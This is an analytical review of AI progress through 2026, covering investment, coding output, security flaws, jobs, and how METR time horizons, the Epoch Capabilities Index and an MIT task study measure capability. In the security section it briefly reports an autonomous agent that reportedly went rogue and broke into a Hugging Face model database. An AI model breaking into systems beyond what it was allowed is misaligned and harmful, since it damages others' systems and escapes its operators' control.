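| Data-centre builders invest over $500 billion | Understanding AI | About $600 billion, on a mid-year estimate for the sector |
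| Forecasts of AGI move later | Cahn | Several prominent forecasts moved earlier |
| $110 billion in annualized revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Cotra | Probably too low |

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, was among those who moved their forecasts earlier. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid 2028 for AI that companies would rather keep than all their human software engineers. Wiblin moved his estimate for AGI about a year earlier.

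It is harder to say whether the computers on order were responsible. Companies were short of computers. The cost of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026, although chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age. This suggests demand grew faster than supply, which fits both the companies' confidence and Cahn's warning about bottlenecks.

No pause had come by the summer, and some of the people building these systems wanted one. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling for an international effort to develop ways of managing the speed of progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's December 2026 newsletter, Amodei then wrote a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, which set out what AI legislation should contain and what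 Anthropic had already done on its own.

### Software and security

Hashim had expected software companies to release products much faster in 2026. They did write more code. Developers uploaded changes to GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, 380 million times in the first quarter, up from 213 million a year before. Proposed changes involving AI agents rose from 83,000 to 2.3 million in ten months. These figures, reported in ETN's *Microsoft data* (2026), come from Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

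Much less of this reached users. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, so it isn't clear that people were using more software. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* (2026) covers what appears to be an earlier version of the study, with more than 100,000 developers. In that version, the effect of agents that work alongside a programmer shrank at each stage towards a finished product, from 741% more lines of code to 65% more proposed changes and 20% more releases.

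Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found that work was piling up in code review. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* summarises their study, which examined records from more than 700 companies between 2021 and March 2026. After a company introduced coding agents, its programmers produced 30% more code, but the rate at which they finished planned tasks and features didn't measurably change. Proposed changes took 49% longer to get through review, and the share that reviewers sent back nearly doubled. People still wrote more than three-quarters of the review comments.

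Programmers noticed the same thing. In a survey by the software company Atlassian, 87% said AI helped them write code faster, according to ITPro's *‘Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes’* (2026). But the share who reported saving at least ten hours a week fell from 68% in 2025 to 25% in 2026. METR's trials showed that surveys are a poor guide to time saved, and people may have become harder to impress. The 30% rise in releases is small compared with the growth in code, but it is still a large effect for a tool that few programmers used two years earlier.

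Security changed more abruptly. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that by mid-November people had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled, to about 1,400. The flaws existed before anyone found them, and finding them lets someone repair them.

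In July an autonomous agent running on OpenAI's technology broke into a database of AI models at Hugging Face, which hosts models for other developers. The Week describes the agent as having gone rogue, whereas criminals and spies had directed the attacks that Anthropic reported in 2025. Two professors at the University of Sydney, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, saw "a gross failure of security governance" at OpenAI and no sign of an emerging superintelligence. Their explanation may well be right, but it is not very reassuring, because more companies run such agents every month and not all will govern them well.

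In early December, according to Mowshowitz, American security agencies and eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged organisations to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. They were responding to recent advances in breaking encryption. Replacing encryption across the economy is slow, so the work will continue past the end of the year.

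### Publishing, users and revenue

On 1 October, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before journals review them, limited each person to two submissions a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more papers with little substance. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, as Times Higher Education reports in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). AI has therefore added work for moderators and readers who may never use it, because they now have about twice as many papers to sort through.

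The number of users grew more slowly than before. OpenAI announced in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) that 1.2 billion people used its products each week by late September. That was at most 50% more than ChatGPT alone had a year earlier, whereas the number had been roughly tripling every year. The increase of about 400 million was also smaller than the previous year's. A product can't triple its audience for long once it reaches a billion people, so the slowdown is weak evidence about demand for better models. But most further growth in the use of ChatGPT will have to come from people doing more with it.

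Revenue kept growing quickly for most of the year. By Wiblin's account, Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $47 billion in May, more than twice OpenAI's in December. OpenAI's reached about $50 billion by November. Cotra's forecast of $110 billion for three companies then looked low, because those two figures add up to $97 billion without xAI or any growth at Anthropic after May. The sum is approximate because Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through partners differently.

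OpenAI's revenue was then about the same at the end of November as two months before, according to a Wall Street Journal report covered in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Two months are too short to establish a trend, and Friar had warned in January that growth would not be smooth. Customers may also have moved to a rival, which would leave total spending on AI unchanged. The pause does cast doubt on Wiblin's view in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were on course for more than $200 billion in revenue between them by the end of the year. That would now require about $150 billion from Anthropic.

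### Jobs

OpenAI predicted in November 2025 that daily life would feel "surprisingly constant" even as AI improved, and that prediction held up well. The American labour market is the clearest example. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026).

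Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) compares this with the bank's estimate that construction tied to data centres employed 319,000 more people than the earlier trend implied. So far, this construction may have created more jobs than companies say AI has cut, though not for the same people.

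Companies' explanations for layoffs are also unreliable. AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026) describes several well-publicised cases. The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February and credited AI, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, gave the same reason for about 1,000 cuts after an investor campaigned for lower costs. When the software company Intuit cut 3,000 jobs, newspapers blamed AI, but the chief executive denied it. Executives have an obvious reason to attribute layoffs to AI rather than to overhiring, so Goldman's count may well be too high.

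But a count of layoffs also leaves out the effect with the best evidence, the drop in hiring of young people that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in occupations exposed to AI. People who are never hired don't appear in layoff counts, and they often find other work or stay in education, which also keeps the unemployment rate down.

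## Do measurements of AI ability show a smooth climb or steps?

METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score, measure AI's abilities more directly than hiring, revenue or software releases do. On both measures, the best models have improved in small, fairly regular steps, and the improvement became faster in 2024. The main candidate for a jump since then is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It was four to five months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend but close to the industry-wide trend.

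### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long its tasks take people. It pays skilled people to attempt them, with bonuses for speed or success, and leaves out everyone who gives up, answers wrongly or runs out of time. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the remaining times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task (√(1 × 4) = 2). In the first version of the test, people had at most eight hours, so METR had to estimate the length of longer tasks.

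AI models then attempt the same tasks. They complete most of the short ones and few of the long ones, and METR fits a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S, to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

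The two readings can be far apart. METR's estimates for Opus 4.6 are about 12 hours at 50% success and about 70 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.6. On that curve, the model would fail one in five 70-minute tasks but complete about 40% of 24-hour tasks. Its chance of success declines gradually as tasks get longer instead of dropping sharply beyond the horizon, similar to the "rising tide" that the MIT study found in workplace tasks.

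Whether progress looks like a jump also depends on the success rate used to measure the horizon. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, two months before Opus 4.6 came out. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose by 82%, from 6.6 hours to 12 hours, but the 80% horizon rose by only 27%, from 55 minutes to 70 minutes.

In METR's first estimate, the 50% horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. Growth then sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025, compared with about 210 historically. He had thought the horizon might reach eight hours by August, because companies had greatly increased reinforcement learning and finished several training runs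 much larger than GPT-4's. GPT-5 reached about three hours, and he saw no very large jumps.

In January 2026 METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Using the new data, *METR Time Horizons* calculates that the horizon was doubling about every 3.5 months, which means tenfold growth a year instead of 3.3-fold. The latest figure, from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, is a slightly longer doubling time of 129 days, with a range of 104 to 158, based on METR's data as of October 2026. The case of Mythos Preview shows why those data lack newer models.

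### How the ECI joins different benchmarks

A single benchmark can't measure AI progress for long, because early models all score close to zero and later ones all score close to 100%. The ECI covers a longer period by linking several dozen benchmarks of different difficulty.

Ho and colleagues described the method in December 2025, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an ability, θ. Each benchmark has a difficulty, b, and a slope, a, which measures how sharply scores rise with ability:

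expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A computer searches for the values of θ, a and b that bring the expected scores as close as possible to the real ones.

Suppose both slopes equal 1, and an older model scores 50% on an easy test and 12% on a hard one. By the formula, the hard test is then two units harder than the easy one. If a newer model scores 50% on the hard test, it must be two units more able than the older model, even if it never took the easy test, where its predicted score would be 88%. With enough overlaps like this, Epoch AI can compare models that have few tests in common.

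Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) gets 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) gets 150. A point has no meaning outside this scale, but the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months, very close to the 129 days in METR's data. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures depend heavily on programming.

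Anthropic calculates its own version of Epoch AI's index, called the AECI, from both internal and public tests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Benjamin Todd guesses that the AECI gives more weight to programming and to work by AI agents, and that, among the best models, mathematics counts for more in Epoch AI's index. A score of 155 on one index does not equal 155 on the other, although the numbers look alike.

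### The trend break of 2024

Epoch AI dated the change of pace using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a new record. It fitted two connected straight lines to the records, trying 5,000 possible dates for the point where they meet. The best fit was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

The evidence for a break in the trend is good, but its date is uncertain. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, two lines described the data better than one in 80 to 90% of them, depending on the statistical criterion. The later slope was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one, and the break fell between March 2023 and August 2024.

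That range ends before September 2024, when OpenAI released the reasoning model o1-preview, yet reasoning models are the usual explanation for the faster pace. The mismatch probably arises because the two fitted lines have to meet, so they can't show a jump. If reasoning models raised scores all at once, the best fit would place the meeting point too early.

In a newer analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI dropped that requirement and fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. Record scores rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 among the others. On the day the first reasoning models came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate, so on this reading scores made a modest jump in 2024 as well as starting to rise faster.

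Since then the climb has been even. Thirteen reasoning models set records between September 2024 and June 2026, and all were within about eight weeks of the line. The table shows six of them, including those furthest from it.

| Model | Date | ECI | Trend line | Distance from trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 | 6 weeks ahead |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 | 5 weeks ahead |
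| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | On trend |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 | 8 weeks behind |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | 6 weeks ahead |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 2 weeks ahead |

Epoch AI fitted the line to these same models, so their progress looks somewhat more regular than it would have against a forecast made in advance. No model in the data beat Fable 5, and by mid-August the record was about seven weeks behind the line, which is within the normal scatter. The data end before the autumn's releases.

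In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI also tried curves that bend upward continuously, and several of them predicted new scores about as well as two straight lines did. The data therefore show that progress sped up, but not whether it did so at one moment or gradually.

The speed-up may also be narrower than it looks. The three measures on which Epoch AI found it consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily use reinforcement learning. The measure without a speed-up gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies had not focused their training on such conditions. That measure also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a speed-up there.

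### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Opus 4.6 scored about 153 on the AECI and Mythos about 161, a gain of 8 points in two months. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would have taken about six months (8 ÷ 15.5 ≈ 0.52 years). Mythos therefore jumped about four months ahead of the earlier trend.

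Those two scores are estimates by eye from Anthropic's chart, but the company's own calculation gives a similar result. It found that Mythos scored 5.8 points above a trend line that rose by 13.6 points a year, so the jump equals about five months of progress at that rate.

The same result looks far more dramatic when expressed as a speed-up. Anthropic fitted one slope to its models before a chosen release and another to those after it, then repeated this with a second choice of release.

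| Break placed at | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

Mythos has the same score in both rows, and the analyst changes only the period over which its lead is spread. A lead of nearly six points adds about 16 points a year to the slope if it built up over the four and a half months after Opus 4.5, but about 35 if it built up over the two months after Opus 4.6. The figure of 4.28 therefore depends as much on how soon Mythos followed Opus 4.6 as on how good Mythos was. Anthropic's 67.4 is higher still and implies a gain of 11 points in two months, so the company may have used different dates. With only one model at the end of the line, nobody could tell a lasting acceleration from a one-off jump.

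For the industry as a whole, there was hardly a jump. Todd cites an outside estimate that Mythos would score about 161 on Epoch AI's index, which he suspects is slightly too high. The industry trend line stood at 159.5 the day Mythos appeared, so Mythos was probably no more than six weeks ahead of it. The estimate is not an independent test of the model, because it was made by converting Anthropic's own scores to the public scale. But it fits the other public scores, in which Anthropic was behind. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 155.0, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 158.6 a month before Mythos.

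Todd thought the most likely explanations were luck, catching up, or an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large, and Anthropic could not keep making increases of that size. Todd also considered two explanations that would imply faster progress from then on. AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive, though he doubted the effect was large enough. Or models might be learning general skills of planning and correcting errors, which would carry over from tasks lasting weeks to tasks lasting months. One of Todd's readers objected that a junior programmer who learns to finish tasks that take several weeks can't then lead a project that takes several years.

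### Running out of hard tasks

A jump on the AECI should also appear in the time horizon. One forecast used the 4.28-fold speed-up, which is equivalent to 8.6 months of progress in two months. At one doubling every three months, that is 2.86 doublings, which would raise Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to 87. The result depends heavily on where the break is placed. With six months of progress and METR's 129-day doubling time, the same calculation gives about 33 hours. Todd used the past relationship between the AECI and the time horizon and estimated about 40 hours.

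METR's own measurement, in May, was "at least 16 hours", a lower limit that contradicts none of the forecasts. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and it had too few for Mythos. The longest task in the collection takes a person about 30 hours, so METR could not have distinguished a 40-hour model from an 87-hour one.

The tests could already barely measure Opus 4.6, which is why the range around its 12-hour estimate was so wide. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that METR's David Rein warned readers to take the noise in that estimate seriously.

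The 80% horizon is a better test of Mythos, since 197 of METR's 228 tasks take less than eight hours. Todd had named it as a figure to watch and expected about six hours. According to Naam, it was about four hours, up from 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. That is 1.8 doublings in two months, compared with half a doubling at METR's usual pace, which puts Mythos five or six months ahead of the trend. The jump on the AECI was close to this, which suggests that it reflected a real advance in programming and not a quirk of Anthropic's scoring.

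In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to claims that Mythos had "broken" METR's chart. He argued that it had done so only at a 50% success rate, which he considers a low bar, and that the existing tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. That is a good reason to prefer the 80% horizon for judging how far people can rely on a model. But Mythos's 80% horizon more than tripled, so the choice of success rate doesn't explain its gain.

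### After Mythos

Later models help to distinguish a one-time jump from an acceleration. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos was announced and was only one point above Anthropic's old trend line. But it was a weaker model than Mythos, and nine days left little time to use Mythos in building it. Fable 5, which followed in June, was almost exactly on the industry's trend line.

The released models alone therefore fit a single step at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, as Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) But in November METR published AECI scores for unreleased Anthropic models, and these rise too steeply for a single step to explain. They raised the estimated speed-up since October 2025 from about 1.7 times to about 1.9, and they are the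 basis for METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were improving twice as fast as before. LessWrong user dprkay redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos also fits well if the slope after it is 1.63 times the earlier one.

Part of Anthropic's acceleration comes from catching up. Its models did speed up on Epoch AI's independent index, rising from 150.0 for Opus 4.5 to 162.5 for Fable 5 in six and a half months, a rate of 23 points a year. But Opus 4.5 was three points below the record when it came out. The record for publicly available AI rose at about 17 points a year over almost the same period, only slightly faster than its trend.

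### Pretraining loss

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published a third kind of measurement, pretraining loss. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning, so a lower loss is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's figures in November and proposed that AI companies use them to help set limits on the pace of development.

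Pretraining loss has the sharpest break of any of the measures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

This improvement may have been delayed, however. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, OpenAI was only catching up after a lull. The lull would also have lowered the average rate for 2022 to 2025, making the later improvement look faster by comparison. METR's comparison alone can't show whether OpenAI has moved ahead of the trend it was on before the lull.

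Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with his company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He considers loss an excellent research tool because it helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds. IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of four OpenAI models.

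| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher on the AECI, about a year's progress at Anthropic's old rate. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Three versions of Anthropic's Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

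Loss and the ability of fully trained models can change pace at different times. Reasoning models made the ECI rise faster in 2024, while OpenAI's loss stayed flat. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI's loss fell quickly, but record ECI scores stayed close to their trend line. Kaplan therefore prefers to judge models after they finish all their training, using measures such as the ECI, and to track separately how much AI speeds up research.

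At about the same time, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best available, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That was fewer than outsiders had generally assumed, which weakens the idea that Anthropic advanced mainly through scale, although Mythos Preview may be an exception.

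Kaplan's charts include three models that Anthropic has not released, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. If Anthropic releases it, the public will see a larger step than the company's researchers did, because the researchers also saw the models in between.

### The charts and real work

Time horizons and benchmark scores come from tasks that testers chose partly because a computer can mark them. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from ordinary work. For example, the tasks involve no cooperation or competition with others, and few limit resources or punish mistakes. Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. Errors in those times could make every horizon too long or too short, but would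 not by themselves make horizons double every few months.

Naam also compares the charts with records of AI's work inside the companies that build it. In September 2026 OpenAI published monthly figures, from January to July, on how often AI had completed tasks of different lengths for its staff. It added later months in November. Google DeepMind released similar figures for a single period. Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on the ECI were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long. The OpenAI figure would be even lower if Naam had not raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

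Naam also finds that the gap is widening. From June to October, the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's trend, and fell even further short of the growth projected in *AI 2027*. Naam concludes that forecasts based on the charts exaggerate both how much AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

The size of the gap is less surprising than it first appears. METR times good programmers who are new to the project, and it has estimated that someone who knows the work well can be up to ten times faster, as Naam acknowledges. If the full tenfold difference applied, only a three- or fourfold gap would remain. *AI 2027* had also warned that real tasks might be much harder for AI than METR's. METR wrote in July that agents might solve many textbook problems without being able to improve the highly optimised methods used at the frontier.

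The gap between horizons on benchmarks and in real work also matters less when growth is exponential. If real-work horizons doubled every 129 days, they would grow 33-fold in about 21 months and reach today's benchmark level in the second half of 2028. Naam accepts the arithmetic but denies that real-work horizons are growing that fast.

His evidence for slower growth is much weaker than his evidence for the gap. METR's trend predicts only about one doubling between June and October, which a few months of noisy data could easily hide. The tasks may also have changed, because people who find AI more useful are likely to give it harder and vaguer work, which would lower its success rate even at the same task length. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids that problem, but its tasks are less like real work.

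Supporters and critics of the charts often argue about different questions. Richard Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* uses Naam's chart to argue against a critic who had cited rapid growth in METR's horizon and the ECI as a sign that transformative AI is near. Naam's figures show that a 40-hour horizon doesn't let a company hand over 40 hours of a researcher's work. They are weak evidence of whether the underlying abilities grow smoothly or in steps, because four months of slower growth could be a lull, a change in the tasks or the start of a new trend.

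Figures from Anthropic would help most, since its models show the steepest recent rise, but it has published nothing as detailed as OpenAI's records. When METR assessed the company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors move faster.

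## Does AI take over work gradually or all at once?

METR's time horizon measures AI mainly on software tasks, and most people do other work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study by Mertens and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech, covers a much wider range of jobs, from waiting tables to managing projects. They found that AI is only slightly worse at long tasks than at short ones, and that newer models do better on tasks of every length. They concluded that AI's ability to do people's work is growing gradually, like a rising tide. The study's ratings are good evidence that average performance on written work has improved gradually, but much weaker evidence about how suddenly AI masters any particular task.

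### How workers graded the AI

Mertens and colleagues began with O*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor divides occupations into 18,786 tasks. They had GPT-4 select the tasks where a language model could save a worker at least 10% of the time, which left 11,768. GPT-5 then turned these into specific cases of about 150 words, each with all the information needed to do the work. In one case, a waiter has to write three separate bills for a table of five, with happy-hour discounts and two tax rates, which takes a person about five minutes. In another, the job is to design a nine-month programme to train future managers at a manufacturing company, and the design takes about a week.

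Forty-one models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, wrote answers of up to 700 words. Mertens and colleagues recruited Americans with at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation to grade the answers, and did not tell them that AI had written them. Each person estimated how long the task would take a worker and graded answers from five models on a scale from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see them. Answers graded 1 to 3 need too much rework to be useful, and those graded 4 to 6 are useful after editing. A 7 means the answer is just good enough to use as it is, an 8 that it is of average quality, and a 9 that it is superior. The researchers count a grade of 7 or more as a success.

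The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings, and 60% of the answers were successful. That average includes some small and old models. Thompson (2026) puts the success rate of the most capable models at about two-thirds in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*.

These rates depend heavily on how good the work has to be. On the curves in the first version of the study, an answer to a two-and-a-half-hour task had a 60% chance of being at least minimally acceptable, 49% of being at least average and 26% of being superior.

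### The success curve

To see how success depends on the length of a task, Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve to all the ratings:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log10(task time in minutes)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of success, and log-odds of 1 mean 73%. For a one-hour task, log10(60) is 1.78, so the log-odds are 1.02 − 0.48 = 0.54, which is a 63% chance. For a ten-hour task, log10(600) is 2.78 and the log-odds are 0.27, which is a 57% chance. A task that takes a person ten times as long is only about six percentage points less likely to succeed. The formula gives 60% for the median task, which takes 165 minutes, and this matches the overall success rate.

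METR's tasks produce a much steeper curve. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's original data, the slope was −1.08 instead of −0.27. The curve for a single model is steeper still, because combining weak and strong models flattens it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's 80% time horizon was about a fifth as long as its 50% horizon, which implies a slope of about −2.

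The table shows what these slopes would mean for three imaginary AI systems that all complete 63% of one-hour tasks.

| Task length | Slope of −0.27 (MIT) | Slope of −1.08 (METR, models combined) | Slope of −2 (METR, single model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 69% | 83% | 93% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 37% | 19% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 17% | 3% |

Now suppose new models do ten-hour tasks as well as the old ones did one-hour tasks. On the steepest curve, success on ten-hour tasks jumps from 19% to 63%, while success on six-minute tasks hardly changes because AI could already do nearly all of them. This is a crashing wave, with the gains concentrated near the limit of what AI can do. On the flat curve, progress is a rising tide, with success on ten-hour tasks going from 57% to 63% and tasks of every other length gaining about as much.

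The contrast is one of degree, and METR's curves may be getting flatter. METR's estimates for Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about −1.4, though the 50% horizon used to calculate it is very uncertain. METR (2026) also warns that its curve has too few parameters to fit the top and bottom separately, so the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement.

### What newer and larger models add

Newer models improved by about the same amount across task lengths. Models released from 2025 onward did about 8 points better than earlier ones on ten-minute tasks and about 9 points better on ten-hour tasks. Mertens and colleagues also found no significant change over time in the slope of performance against task length for the best models.

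Larger models had the biggest advantage on short tasks. Models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) beat smaller ones by about 10 points on ten-minute tasks, 7 on ten-hour tasks and 5 on hundred-hour tasks. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may require extra training in how to combine shorter steps.

The best models' success rate on tasks of about 90 minutes rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect the best models to succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. The projection assumes that the log-odds of success keep rising by 0.41 a year, which gives a success rate of about 94% on a 90-minute task at the start of 2030. The same trend would not reach 99% until 2034, because each further percentage point takes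 longer as success approaches 100%.

Success rates also varied by type of work. In the first version of the study, they ranged from 47% for legal tasks to 73% for installation, maintenance and repair, where the text-based work includes troubleshooting and documentation. The slopes varied too, and the steepest was −0.93, for personal care and service. In about three-quarters of the job families, the researchers could not distinguish the slope from zero.

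### A doubling time of 2.7 months

In the enlarged study, the length of task that the best models complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. That seems faster than METR's recent figure of 129 days, or just over four months. But the success rate on tasks of a fixed length rises by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

Both figures describe the same improvement. The curve for the best models has a slope of −0.31 per tenfold increase in task length, slightly steeper than the curve for all models, and rises by 0.41 a year. A year's gain therefore offsets 0.41 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 1.33 tenfold increases in task length. That is about 21-fold growth, or 4.4 doublings a year, one every 2.7 months. The same gain raises a success rate of 50% to 60%, and one of 70% to 78%. With METR's combined slope of −1.08, a yearly gain of 0.41 would double the task length only every nine and a half months.

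When success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, a small rise in success means a huge increase in the length of task that models can complete half the time. The fitted trend puts this 50% time horizon for the best models at about 30 hours in mid-2024 and about 1,400 hours, or eight months of full-time work, in the third quarter of 2025. The second figure is not credible, because 90% of the tasks in the study's first version took 30 hours or less. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, which is safer. Their doubling time for the horizon is not evidence that AI is improving faster at office work than at programming.

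The two versions of the study show how sensitive the doubling time is.

| | First version, March 2026 | Enlarged version, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | More than 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Ratings | 17,205 | 60,845 |
| Slope of the curve | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| Doubling time for task length | 3.8 months | 2.7 months |
| Time for the failure rate to halve | 2.4 to 3.2 years | 2.2 to 2.8 years |
| Projected success rate | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

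The doubling time fell by more than a quarter, although the yearly gain in success hardly changed. A change in procedure may explain part of the flatter slope. Until February 2026, raters saw the models' answers in a fixed order, and their ratings give a slope of −0.36. The researchers then began to shuffle the answers, and the later ratings give a slope of −0.24. The later ratings make up about four-fifths of the enlarged data, so the newer, flatter curve is probably more accurate.

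### Why the curve is flat

A flat curve could mean that AI handles long work almost as well as short work, or that the time a person needs is a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, favor the second explanation of the MIT result, and the data support them. Including task length improves the curve's fit to individual ratings by only about half a percent, compared with assuming the same chance of success for every task.

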